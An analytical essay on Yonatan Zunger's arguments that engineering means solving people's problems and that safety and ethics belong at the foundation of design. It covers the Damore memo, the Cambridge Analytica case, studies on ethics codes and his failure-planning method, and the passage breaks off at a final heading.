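# Yonatan Zunger on engineering, people and ethics in design

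## The 2017 essays on engineering as solving people's problems

Yonatan Zunger is a software engineer and former theoretical physicist who works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence at Microsoft. Since 2017 he has argued, in essays and interviews, that engineering means solving people's problems and that safety and ethics are therefore part of design. He has also argued that engineers should plan for a system's failures from the first day. The argument reached a wide audience in August 2017, when he responded to a memo about women in engineering at Google, which he had just left.

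### From storage systems to people's safety

Zunger's work on search and storage at Google was engineering as most people picture it, where the difficulty is in the machines. He joined the company in 2003 to work on search. According to CRN's *Microsoft Recruits Top Twitter, Google Engineer For Security Role*, he led the project behind TeraGoogle, a search engine that could handle a hundred times as many documents as others of its day at a twentieth of the cost. It served over 95 percent of the documents in Google search for more than ten years. He later led the design of a storage system whose uses included Gmail attachments and Google Photos.

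In 2011 Zunger became chief technology officer for Google's social products, just before the company launched its social network, Google+. In *Navigating AI Safety and Security Challenges with Yonatan Zunger* (2024), an interview on Microsoft's security programme The BlueHat Podcast, he recalled seeing within three weeks that the hard part of the job was people's safety, in which he included security, privacy, abuse, harassment and policy.

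A social network can work exactly as its engineers intended and still cause harm, because a comment it carries from one person to another can be a threat. Remedies such as the report button also depend on how people behave, which nobody would discover by reading the code. Zunger pointed out that users file false abuse reports in bulk to get people they dislike thrown off a service.

In a 2025 question-and-answer article from Microsoft he went further and said that the hard parts of the social job "had nothing to do with technology". That is an overstatement, because his own remedies for harassment are design changes, down to the number of steps a user must take to make a comment disappear. It would be more accurate to say that engineers have to understand what people do to each other before they can define the technical problem.

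In 2017 Zunger left Google, where he was a distinguished engineer on the privacy team, for Humu, a start-up that applied behavioural science to working life. USENIX's *Yonatan Zunger*, a 2019 speaker biography, gives his title at Humu as Chief Ethics Officer and Distinguished Engineer. He moved to Twitter in 2020 and to Microsoft in late 2022, first as chief technology officer for identity and network access. SecurityWeek later listed him among Microsoft's new deputy chief information security officers (CISOs), with AI as his domain. Microsoft's *Yonatan Zunger posts* gives his present title as Deputy CISO and CVP (corporate vice president) of AI Safety and Security.

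### The reply to the Google memo

In July 2017 James Damore, a software engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo criticising the company's diversity policies. He argued that biological differences in the average preferences and abilities of men and women may partly explain why fewer women work in technology, and that the company's culture shamed dissenters into silence. The memo leaked in early August, and Google fired him on 7 August.

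Zunger had posted his answer on Medium two days before the firing, in an essay titled "So, about this Googler's manifesto." This account of the essay relies on press reports, several of which quote its main passages. Part of the essay concerned Damore's conduct. McGirt (2017), in *Dueling Google Memos Reveal a Company Struggling With Culture Change*, reported that Zunger would have fired Damore on the day the memo appeared. Zunger also complained that he had spent half a day talking to people and cleaning up after the memo, although he no longer worked at Google.

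The lasting part of Zunger's essay was about engineering, which he thought Damore had misunderstood. The Christian Science Monitor's *Monitor Daily Intro for August 8, 2017* (2017) summarizes his view that successful engineering is less about building things than about fixing problems for people. The reasoning is roughly as follows. People want a system because they have a problem or want to do something they cannot yet do. The engineer's task is to meet that need, and the system is only the means. An engineer who misunderstands the need will build the wrong thing, however well it runs, so finding out what people need is part of engineering. Engineering also involves working with colleagues, because nobody builds a large system alone.

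Zunger therefore described engineering as "all about cooperation, collaboration, and empathy", towards both colleagues and customers. He argued that the traits Damore's memo had described as female were "the core traits which make someone successful at engineering". Damore, by contrast, had proposed that Google "de-emphasize empathy", according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer's Leaked 'Gender Diversity' Essay Draws Massive Response*, arguing that empathy leads people to reason from anecdotes and to favour those who resemble them.

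Zunger has kept the premise but changed the wording. In the 2025 article from Microsoft, he defined engineering as "the art of building systems to solve problems". The definition is easier to defend now that it includes building again.

### How much of engineering the claim covers

Readers on Slashdot raised bridge design as an obvious counterexample. One hoped that the designers of the bridge he drove over every day did not think engineering was all about empathy. Another wanted at least one person on the team to remember mathematics, metallurgy and wind resonance. A commenter speaking for structural engineers replied that everybody on such a team knows the mathematics from college, and that the hard part is dealing with budgets, schedules, inspectors and six contractors. The commenter added that a correct design is no help if the steel goes uninspected because the site engineer had a shouting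 match with the inspection company's foreman. These anonymous remarks prove nothing about the profession, but they show what the disagreement was about.

One of them cited the 1981 collapse of the walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City as a failure of cooperation. The case supports both camps. The builders changed how the steel rods held up the walkways, and nobody recalculated the load on the joints before the change went through. Better communication might have caught the error, but only by getting someone to do that calculation.

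The 2017 essay conflates two claims. The first is that engineering exists to solve problems that people have, which is hard to dispute and holds for a bridge as well as for a social network. The second is that a good engineer must be good at understanding people. This follows from the first only if the person who builds the system must also work out what is needed. Often someone else can do that and hand over a specification. For example, a team told to store a given number of files at a given cost can do much of the work without thinking about anybody's feelings.

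Zunger's own career suggests that how much of an engineer's work concerns people varies by job. He says the hard part of the social job turned out not to be infrastructure, which implies that infrastructure had been the hard part before. Seniority matters too. He described Damore as "not someone senior", and he was writing from near the top of a very large company, where much of the work is getting other engineers to agree. According to CRN, he later summed up his job at Twitter as talking to people, finding out what was broken and fixing it, which is a fair description of a distinguished engineer's week but probably not of a new graduate's. In the passages the press quoted, he argued from experience and gave no data on how engineers in general spend their time.

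So "all about" is too strong. The claim about skill gets stronger as software gets closer to people's dealings with one another, because the specification of such software can't be separated from its design. Whoever decides which comments a stranger can post under a photograph is deciding how people may treat each other, even if the decision looks technical. By 2024 Zunger was making a similar distinction. On The BlueHat Podcast, he grouped AI with social media, search and gaming as software that involves people so closely that it raises the same kinds of problem.

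### Interest in people and interest in things

Defenders of the memo instead pointed to differences in who wants to do the work, without disputing Zunger's account of it. Damore had written that women on average are more interested in people, and men in things. The psychologist David Schmitt thought that some sex differences were too small to matter for performance at Google, but he called the differences in occupational interests quite large and thought they likely played some role in who ends up working there. The columnist Megan McArdle said that the point about interests matched her own experience. A Slashdot reader added that the gender split in software, about 80 to 20, is mild compared with the one in nursing or bricklaying.

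This reply has merit, because Zunger's argument, as reported, is about the traits that make an engineer successful. A person can have all of those traits and still prefer to become a doctor. Even if empathy helps engineers, empathetic people may not want to be engineers, so his argument does not refute the memo's claim about interests.

But if engineering is as much about people as Zunger holds, an interest in people ought to draw women towards it, and it is puzzling that more don't enter the field. Perhaps the early years of the work are mostly about things, and the people come later. Perhaps students have the wrong picture of the job. Zunger seems to have believed this, since he told Damore that anyone who had promised him a field without people or feelings had lied to him. Or other obstacles may keep women out. The psychologist Alice Eagly thought biology was probably part of the explanation,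 but warned that it affects employment only indirectly and that other causes could not be ruled out. Psychologists and biologists who commented on the memo disagreed about whether Damore had the science right.

Zunger, too, claimed a difference between women and men. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, he wrote that society teaches women to pay closer attention to what others feel, and that this makes them better engineers. He attributed the difference to upbringing, which a society can change. Still, Ari Balogh, a Google vice-president, had objected to the memo because it suggested that most women or most men feel or act in a certain way, and that objection also applies to Zunger's claim. Zunger's thesis does not depend on this claim. If engineering requires an understanding of people, every engineer needs it, regardless of how women and men differ on average.

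Damore's complaint about empathy deserved more attention than it got in the uproar. An engineer who imagines himself in the user's place tends to imagine a user much like himself. Zunger later in effect conceded this on The BlueHat Podcast, where he said that no one person can think of everything an attacker or an affected person might be living through, so a team needs members with widely different experience who feel free to speak up. On this view, empathy depends less on the individual engineer's talent than on who is on the team and whether the others listen.

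### Understanding people does not settle how to treat them

Suppose the premise is right, and the engineer does have to understand people. A confidence trickster has to understand them too.

In the same interview, Zunger explained how a person reacts to an abusive comment. The emotional response rises within about half a second to two seconds and takes minutes to fade. If the comment stays on the screen, every further look sets off another spike on top of the last. He concluded that users should be able to get rid of the comment within about five seconds, before they are asked what category of abuse it was. Someone paid to keep people agitated and scrolling could apply the same psychology just as correctly and conclude that the comment should stay on the screen.

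Humu raises the question in a milder form. Zunger described its business, in remarks quoted by CRN, as using data and behavioural science to reduce turnover and absenteeism and raise productivity, by making each worker's job better. Where a better job and higher output go together, everyone gains. Where they come apart, the company pays the bill and the worker is the one whose behaviour changes. Nothing in the idea of solving people's problems decides between them, because both have problems. (The following year Zunger took up a much harsher case of knowledge about people turned against them, the Cambridge Analytica affair.)

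In his 2017 formula, Zunger names colleagues and customers as the people who deserve an engineer's empathy, but many of the people a system affects are neither. To base an ethics on the premise that engineering means solving people's problems, he must also say, at least, whose problems count and what an engineer may do to some people while solving the problems of others. The press reports of the August essay cover neither point.

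### "Asking the Right Questions About AI"

Zunger published a second long essay on Medium, "Asking the Right Questions About AI", in October 2017. News coverage of him from that year focuses on the Google memo, and the survey of his writing in CRN omits the AI essay, so its argument has to be learned from the essay itself. He discussed the idea in the title, that a machine may answer the wrong question very well, on The BlueHat Podcast in 2024. That interview is good evidence of his view at the time but only indirect evidence of what he wrote in 2017.

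Zunger's example was software for recommending criminal sentences that the news organisation ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The makers wanted to predict who would commit another crime, so that courts could give those people longer sentences. They took care to leave race out of the inputs but included income and neighbourhood, which together are a good proxy for race in much of the United States.

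Zunger thought the deeper problem was what the software predicted. Nobody can directly observe who commits a crime, so its makers used criminal charges as a substitute. But some offenders are more likely to be charged than others. If 200 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a crime, and 60 percent of the offenders in one group are charged but only 30 percent in the other, the records will show 120 offenders in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that fits those records perfectly will rate the first group as twice as dangerous, although both groups committed crimes at the same rate. Longer sentences can then help make the prediction come true, because people who cannot find lawful work afterwards are more likely to offend again.

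Zunger concluded that the makers had basically built a system to predict race, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. He shows that the scores will carry the bias of policing and charging, but leaves open how well the scores also predict future crime. That bias is still a serious flaw, and more computing power or a better algorithm would not remove it, because the error is in the choice of what to predict.

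The case also shows why Zunger looks beyond the software. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system or one of its parts can go wrong. One failure mode of this model is giving a high score to someone who would never have offended again, as any statistical model sometimes will. The effect of a wrong score depends on the court, and according to Zunger the recommendations went through almost automatically. He therefore wants engineers to examine the software and the people and procedures around it as one system, which specialists call a *sociotechnical system*. The court system bought this software, but the people it could harm were defendants, who were neither the engineers' colleagues nor their customers.

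## The argument that safety and ethics are the foundation of design

In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the Facebook data of some 50 million people, most of whom had never dealt with the firm. Zunger responded with a series of tweets and then, on 22 March, an essay in The Boston Globe, *Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it* (2018). He had described what engineers are for in August 2017, and he now argued that the whole profession was neglecting half of the job.

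### The comparison with older fields

Zunger's first premise is that computer science is a field of engineering. It builds systems for other people to use, and those systems are becoming as central to life as roads and bridges.

The second premise is historical. Chemistry had dynamite and poison gas, and physics had the atomic bomb. Medicine had thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Civil engineering had a series of bridge, building and dam collapses. Before these events, Zunger wrote, people in each field thought mainly about the good they could do. Afterwards they knew how their work could do harm, and they changed how they worked. Engineers and doctors adopted codes of ethics and licences, and biologists and psychologists set up boards to review research. Physicists and chemists rarely teach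 courses on ethics, but they discuss it with students from their first days.

The third premise is that computing has had no such change and that its engineers still leave safety and ethics to specialists. Zunger concluded that they should treat both as "the foundations of all design".

The argument rests mainly on its first premise. People who build things for others should care what those things do to them, and this is clear without the example of Hiroshima. The history shows that a profession can change its habits, but that great harm may come first. Such a change also settles little. Zunger himself noted that after the war some physicists campaigned for arms control while others went on developing weapons.

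His examples also mix two sorts of disaster. A bridge that collapses has failed, and an engineer can prevent that by designing the bridge better. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did what its designers built it to do, so a better design would not have made it harmless. Yet Zunger ended the essay by warning that computing might suffer its own bridge collapse or, worse, its own Hiroshima, as if the second were a bigger case of the first.

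The blog post *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?* preserves Zunger's tweets in order, and they show his argument changing within days. He first wrote that biology had long lacked a reckoning of its own. Readers reminded him of eugenics, and he included it in the essay. He also shifted the blame from young engineers to business leaders. The tweets compare the engineers to children in a toy shop full of loaded rifles, but in the essay the children are business leaders who rush products out. This shift matters because an engineer who has never thought about harm needs education, while one whose employer won't wait needs some way to make the employer listen.

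### Planning for failure from the first day

Reliability specialists at technology companies already work through what might make a service crash and how they would respond. Zunger proposed that engineers ask the same "what-ifs" about harm to people, with as much rigour as the product calls for, just as a tent doesn't need to be built to the standards of a skyscraper.

In April he explained the idea in an NPR interview, which appears on WFAE as *The Ethics Of Tech*. He said building a system and making it run well are the easy parts, but added, "Professionals think about how a system will fail." Designers tend to imagine a user who does what they expect, and forget hostile users and ordinary users whose lives differ a little from the designers' own.

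Zunger's example was a feature that makes everyone's address book 5 percent more efficient, but gets three people killed because it leaks their details to their stalkers. This can happen even if the software has no bugs. A team that measures efficiency will see the improvement but not the deaths. Somebody has to think of the stalker beforehand, and a person who has had to hide from one is more likely to.

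Zunger therefore wanted a diverse working group involved from day one, with enough support to get its concerns treated as safety issues. He contrasted it with a compliance department that arrives at the end and says no, when the business leader will answer that the product has to launch and it is too late to change it. This is a good argument for raising concerns early, since changing a sketch costs less than changing a finished product. It does less to show that the group will win when the change is expensive at every stage. Google had an internal ethics team, whose co-lead, Timnit Gebru, wrote a paper in 2020 on the risks of large language models. Communications of the ACM recounts that managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors, and that she left in a bitter dispute. Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading member of the team.

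Zunger's model for regulation was the building code. Almost everyone wants building codes, he said, but few people want elected representatives to choose the insulation for a garage. Society should set the goals, and people who understand the field should work out how to meet them. This division works well for fire safety, where people agree on the goal, but people often disagree about what the goal should be for privacy or harassment. Many of the people who understand the systems best also work for the companies that the rules would bind.

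### Two kinds of harm in the Cambridge Analytica case

Zunger opened the essay by calling Cambridge Analytica's product a weapon that "worked exactly as intended". The facts are more complicated than that, as Phillips set out for the US Federal Trade Commission in *Opinion of the Commission* in 2019. The firm, by then bankrupt, did not contest them.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook could predict personality traits. Cambridge Analytica wanted such predictions for American voters, so it turned to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university who already had an app on Facebook. The app drew its data through the Graph API, Facebook's interface for outside developers, which at the time let an app collect the profiles of its users and their friends. Some 250,000 to 270,000 Americans took Kogan's survey for a few dollars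 each, and through them the app reached 50 to 65 million friends. Kogan trained a model on the people who had answered the survey, then used it to score the friends from their likes alone. The scores were useful to the firm because it could match them to voter records.

The firm collected the data as intended, but it is doubtful that it succeeded in using the data to manipulate people. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined the firm's computers and found mostly standard, freely available tools. It judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and it found that some of the firm's staff doubted them. It could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. The firm wronged the people whose data it took, whether or not the manipulation worked.

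Planning for failure inside Cambridge Analytica would not have protected the people whose data it collected. According to Phillips, half of the survey participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. The firm saw this as a failure and responded by adding a false promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information. People who are good at anticipating failure can use that skill to make a harmful product work better.

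The method could, however, have helped Facebook. The friends had never touched the app, so an obvious question was what a dishonest developer might do with their profiles. In April 2014 Facebook announced that a new version of the interface would cut off friends' data, but it gave existing apps a year to comply. In May, the ICO found, Kogan asked for extended access beyond that year. Facebook refused because his request broke its terms of service, but it left the app running for the rest of the year. In June he signed the contract to supply Cambridge Analytica's parent company. A grace period helps honest developers adjust, but anyone anticipating misuse would have asked who else might use the time, and would have looked again at Kogan's app after refusing his request.

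Still, Facebook may have foreseen the risk. Zunger wrote that the Graph API had alarmed many engineers since its launch in 2010. He told NPR that Facebook had built the system almost specifically so that companies could easily harvest information about networks of people. If he is right, managers would have learned nothing new from a review, because access to friends' data was close to the system's purpose. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes the same difficulty in AI, where engineers often apply ethical principles long after someone senior has decided to build a system for a given client. Preventing harm may then mean refusing the client, which the people in charge of ethics seldom have the power to do.

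### Whether computing had already had its reckoning

Two days after the essay appeared, John Gilmore (2018), a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded to it on a mailing list. He quoted a speech that John Perry Barlow, another co-founder, had given at a computing conference 24 years earlier. Barlow's audiences kept complaining that he wanted them to be social philosophers when their work was bus architecture, the design of the channels that carry data inside a computer. Barlow replied that social philosophers would not understand bus architecture for a long time, so the engineers would have to do the social philosophy themselves.

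Gilmore was right that the discussion was old. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in the field, had adopted a code of ethics in 1972. But the complaint Barlow kept hearing is the attitude Zunger objected to. The speech is evidence that some people in computing had thought about their responsibilities, and that many of their colleagues considered such thinking someone else's job.

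The Therac-25 accidents seem to raise a harder problem, because they show that software had killed people long before 2018. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Zunger himself cited it in The Boston Globe, where he put the deaths at three and argued that computing had suffered disasters without learning the lesson. This answers the objection but weakens his historical argument, because if disasters don't reliably change a field, something else must explain why bridge collapses changed civil engineering. Zunger doesn't say what that is in the essay. One possible explanation is that a bridge falls in public and someone has signed the drawings. Few people outside a hospital deal with a radiation machine, and most programmers could decide that the lesson was for makers of medical devices.

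### Ethics or public policy

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and former editor of Communications of the ACM, rejected the diagnosis in January 2019. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, he compared computing with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Cars brought crashes, and the fatality rate fell over the next century because of safer cars and roads, driving licences and laws against drunk driving, not ethics training for drivers. Vardi thought the problem with collecting personal data to sell advertising was that many countries allowed it. He wrote that it was unreasonable to expect companies to give up a legal and very profitable business. He argued that computing had a public policy crisis, which should be addressed through law.

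The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zunger was addressing the people who design the car, and Vardi lists safer cars among the measures that worked. Zunger had also told NPR that he wanted regulation and other mandatory mechanisms. But Vardi was right about profit. A company that makes its money from personal data will not stop doing so because its engineers have learned to consider how stalkers could use its products.

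Vardi changed his mind in late 2024, writing in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* that his anxiety about the harm done by computing had risen dramatically. Over five years of columns he had complained that technology companies were too powerful, that their business models were unethical and that technology was polarising society, but he had not asked whether it was ethical to work for these companies. The ACM code tells computing professionals to support the public good, and he did not see them applying it to their own jobs. His example was Uber under its founder, Travis Kalanick. He wrote that many employees knew about the company's misconduct and stayed, and that a whistleblower leaked its files only in 2022. He believed the ethics crisis was that workers at the big companies were, by and large, not asking themselves hard questions.

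This is a smaller concession to Zunger than the title suggests. Vardi still held that he had been right to call for laws. His new point is about where people choose to work, whereas Zunger's essay is mostly about how they design. He offered no data on what the workers ask themselves. One reader replied that he was blaming individuals for the structure of an industry. Another, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, described finding jobs at both companies that were directly about keeping users safe.

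### What teaching and codes can change

Casey Fiesler, who studies and teaches technology ethics, applied Zunger's phrase about specialities to universities. In How We Get to Next's *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*, she argued that engineers treat ethics as someone else's job partly because their teachers do. Universities usually teach ethics in a separate course near the end of the degree, after students have spent years learning what computer science is. In the 1990s, experts had recommended that departments build ethics into the core of the subject. The head of one computer science department wrote back that discussing the social impact of computing "is not doing computer science". Fiesler wanted students to learn to think through consequences when they first learn to code, just as they learn to test and debug.

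She also saw a problem with licences, which Zunger had listed as one way to enforce ethics. People don't need a degree to do harm with code. Kogan was a psychologist, and Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, had taught himself data science. A licensing scheme for computer scientists might have missed both.

The evidence on teaching is mixed. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes studies by Horton and colleagues in which an ethics module in a technical course raised students' confidence in handling ethical problems. The scores fell between semesters and recovered when students took another module, but they are students' ratings of themselves. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from schools that taught some AI ethics, yet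 most still ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show whether the teaching had any effect.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested a code of ethics more directly. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company valued strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with a customer, and chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

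The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. When the researchers dropped two students who seemed not to have read the code, the result was the same.

| Dilemma modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal | Would build software to evade the test |
|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 |
| Students not shown the code | 7 of 34 |
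| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 |
| Professionals not shown the code | 21 of 56 |

A modest effect could go undetected in groups this small, and people may act differently in a real job. Several earlier experiments in other fields did find fewer unethical choices when people had a code in front of them. The experiment also tested the effect of reading a code when participants had nothing at stake, whereas Zunger proposed a code that could end the career of anyone who broke it.

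One result fits his history rather well. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an inspection. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have built the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have (p = .013). Students may learn something from the story of a disaster that they don't learn from a list of principles, or those who follow such news may already have been more careful. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

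### When the employer's incentives point the other way

Engineers at Volkswagen foresaw the harm and, as McNamara and colleagues note, objected to their managers, but the cars went on sale anyway. If an employer profits from a harmful design, it may not act on an engineer's plan for dealing with failures, however careful the plan is.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. Because the respondents chose to take part, their answers can't show how common such concerns are, but they do show how engineers and their employers handled them. The outcome depended largely on how much of the business a concern called into question. When one engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, it was investigated immediately, because accidents had already frightened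 everyone. He also objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and proposed that the software flag borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in raising it, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

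Zunger's method suits the crane and perhaps the insurance feature, where a change to the design would remove the harm. It offers little help to the engineer at the payday lender. In cases between these, engineers made progress in several ways. One steered a project away from identifying faces by arguing that the team was too small to do it. Another, who thought that rushing out an update to hospital software would endanger patients, told a manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it, and management reconsidered. Some people avoided taking part by asking for another project, but this left the work to colleagues. Resigning sometimes ended a project that depended on one person, but in another case the company hired a replacement.

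All of these were easier for respondents with savings or no dependents, while engineers on work visas could lose the right to stay in the country along with their job. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey by researchers in Oslo in which 74 percent of 421 developers said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. Some may have thought such a feature was justified, since the examples included security tools. But more than half of the sample regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company.

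Zunger had foreseen that an employer might replace an engineer who refused to break the rules. In The Boston Globe he argued that a replacement would be hard to find if breaking the rules would end an engineer's career, and that a competitor could not gain by ignoring the rules if they bound the whole industry. This is the essay's best answer to the objection from incentives, because it makes refusals harder for employers to get around instead of asking each engineer to be brave. But it works only if companies may not hire people outside the profession for the same task. A professional society can't impose that restriction by itself, so it would take a law, as Vardi had said in 2019.

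The law also affects where an engineer can turn after losing an argument at work. The Volkswagen engineers could have gone to the regulators, because the emissions were illegal. An engineer whose employer is doing something harmful but legal can only try to persuade the employer, the public or the legislature.

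## How to design a system for failure

Zunger's method for noticing the harms a system could cause starts with a distinction between two kinds of engineering, which he explained on The BlueHat Podcast. *Product engineering* is the study of how a system will work, and *safety engineering* is the study of how it will fail. He called treating them as separate disciplines one of the "great curses" of modern computer science.

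Zunger's main objection to leaving safety to specialists is that they arrive too late, a complaint he made about compliance departments in 2018. A small early change to a product's basic design can remove a whole group of problems without changing the product's purpose. He has seen projects get within two weeks of launch before someone pointed out a basic flaw, which delayed them by another six months. Relying on specialists also leaves gaps between teams. In *How to deploy AI safely*, he warns that a security team may mistake something for a privacy problem while the privacy team mistakes it for a security problem, so neither deals with it.

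Zunger said on the podcast that civil engineers are "safety engineers who occasionally build bridges". Separating safety review from design does have one advantage, though, because an outside checker has no launch date to meet and may not share the designers' assumptions. Microsoft has a red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, and Zunger also expects reviewers to look at a system before its release. His complaint makes most sense if he means that designers may ask specialists for help but can't leave all the thinking about failure to them.

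### The three principles

In BlueHat IL's *What does AI safety and security mean?* (2025), a keynote at a security conference, Zunger presented safety work as a return to basic engineering technique. He reduces it to three principles:

1. The whole system is in scope, including its people, and so is every kind of harm.
2. Engineers should know what can go wrong and have a plan for each item.
3. The work starts with the idea for the system and stops when the system shuts down.

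Under Zunger's second principle, a plan may change the design, let another part of the system compensate, or just ensure that the team will notice the failure and have the tools to respond. Nobody could follow the principle if every plan had to prevent the failure. He also wants a plan for surprises, since no list of failures is complete. The third principle is needed because systems and their surroundings change. A new group of users can introduce a new way to fail even if the code hasn't changed.

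Under the first principle, people are part of the system, so their predictable mistakes are failure modes of the system, and engineers who attribute a failure to "user error" still have to explain why the error happened. Zunger (2024), in *Our Responsibility As Engineers*, illustrated this with the Therac-25, the radiation machine he had cited in The Boston Globe. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger one at a tungsten target to produce X-rays. Earlier models selected the mode with an electromechanical interlock, but the Therac-25 used software. If an operator selected X-rays and switched to electrons within eight seconds, the beam stayed at high current. The screen showed messages such as "MALFUNCTION 54", which did not distinguish a deadly fault from a trivial one. Operators pressed "proceed" because that was normally the right thing to do.

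Zunger calls "operator error" a euphemism for "UX failure", where the user experience includes the whole working procedure as well as the screen. This goes too far if applied to every accident, because some operators really are reckless, but it is a good rule for designers. Blaming an operator for ignoring a warning won't reduce the number of harmless warnings the next operator sees, whereas the designer can change the warnings.

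Adding a person who can overrule the machine doesn't help much if that person has reasons not to. Zunger's example is VioGén, a Spanish system for domestic violence cases. Police officers answer 35 yes-or-no questions, and a model assigns one of five levels of risk, which shapes the protection the victim gets. Officers and judges can override the rating, but they accept it more than 95 percent of the time. Zunger points out that overriding it makes more work for the police, who use the system to save work.

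He also reports that, in a close study of 98 of the 247 deaths so far, 56 percent of the victims had a rating of "negligible" or "low". This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all cases get such ratings. If most do, many deaths will occur among them even when the model sorts cases correctly. Zunger allows that the system may be reducing deaths overall.

### Looking for failures from three sides

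Zunger has engineers go through the system three times to find what can go wrong. They first take each part and ask what happens if it makes an error or receives malformed, unexpected or malicious input. They then ask what an attacker might want to achieve with the system and how the attacker would do it. An attacker here is anyone with a purpose the designers did not intend, whether or not it is malicious. Finally, they consider the people affected, who may never have used the system, and ask what in their lives makes them vulnerable and how those people could respond.

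A mistake by Zunger's own team shows why one pass is not enough. When Google+ launched, every profile had to show a name, a picture and a gender. The software needed the gender to form sentences like "X shared a picture with you" in many languages. The field worked, so an engineer checking the parts would have found nothing wrong with it, but one starting from the attacker would have noticed that the company was about to publish a list of women with photographs. People immediately began scraping the service for women and sharing links to their pictures, while other users pestered women with crude proposals. Zunger thinks this hurt the product for months, because the first users of a social network set its culture, which determines who joins next.

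Everyone who made the decision was a man, and Zunger uses the case to support his call for varied teams. But he also says that a product manager had raised the problem a few weeks before launch and that the team did not prioritise fixing it. A longer list of possible failures would not have helped, because the team knew about this one and misjudged how much it mattered.

### From threat scenarios to intervention points

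For each item on the list, the engineers write out the *threat scenario*, the sequence of events that leads from the failure or misuse to harm. In a scenario of harassment in comments, the service shows someone's post to a stranger, the stranger writes an abusive comment, the service displays it, and the owner of the post reads it and keeps coming back to it. Each step is a possible *intervention point*, where a change could prevent or reduce the harm. The service could introduce different people to each other, restrict who may comment, hold some comments back, or make comments easier to remove.

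The engineers then compare scenarios. Restricting comments to friends would stop the stranger, but not a former partner who is still on the friends list. Letting the owner of a post delete any comment beneath it helps against both, and against spam. Zunger finds that a few intervention points often address many scenarios, so a team can choose its first measures without estimating probabilities.

In his 2024 slides, Zunger ranks the possible responses to a failure scenario. The best is to eliminate it, followed by making it rarer or less severe. After that come giving users a way to solve the problem themselves and having a response ready for when things go wrong. The team then repeats the process on the improved design. Some failures will still get through, so Zunger asks how the team will know when one has happened and what they will do.

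### The abuse-report button

The button for reporting a comment belongs to that last stage, and it has to serve both the user and the operator, who want different things. The user wants the comment gone within Zunger's five seconds and its author kept away. The operator wants a report detailed enough for its staff to tell whether the comment broke a rule, whether the author is a danger to others or is having a private quarrel, and whether the report is itself an attempt to get an opponent banned. A form that collects all this before removing the comment gives the operator good data but makes the upset user wait.

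Zunger's design serves the user first. One press makes a comment disappear, and the operator gets its evidence separately. If strangers report a user's comments unusually often, for example, that user is probably the problem. Moderators can also keep a record of posts that almost break a rule, because practised harassers learn what the rules allow and stay just within them. Even if no single post justifies removal, Zunger would ban an account with many such posts.

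The design works because the two decisions need different amounts of evidence. Removing a comment from the user's own post does the commenter little harm, so the service can do it on request, even when the request is unfair. Banning the commenter does far more harm, and a single press is weak grounds for it, which is one reason Zunger says that people must review the reports.

The test based on strangers can fail, because an organised group of strangers can report someone in bulk and make him look like a harasser. Removed comments should also be hidden from view but kept in the records, since someone who receives threats may later need them for the police. Designers would find both problems by repeating the search for failures.

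### The safety plan

The team writes all of this down in a *safety plan*, which lists the risks and the response to each. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger asks that the plan include a short description of the system and the problem it is meant to solve, because otherwise later readers, including its writers, won't understand it. A reviewer should ask whether the plan covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the responses make sense. The second question is much easier to answer, because nothing in the plan shows that a risk is missing. That is a good reason to show the list to many people early on.

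The plan can also help with the reluctant employers described in the previous section. In his slides, Zunger describes a "mean but effective trick". The engineer tells an executive that the team is writing the playbook for a system and that a certain event would force the leadership to make tough calls, then asks, "Are you the decision-maker for this?" An executive who has been ignoring the risk has to accept responsibility for it or find out who has it. Zunger doesn't claim that this always works, and the last reason he lists for leaders neglecting safety is that some "literally don't care".

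### Should engineers multiply likelihood by impact?

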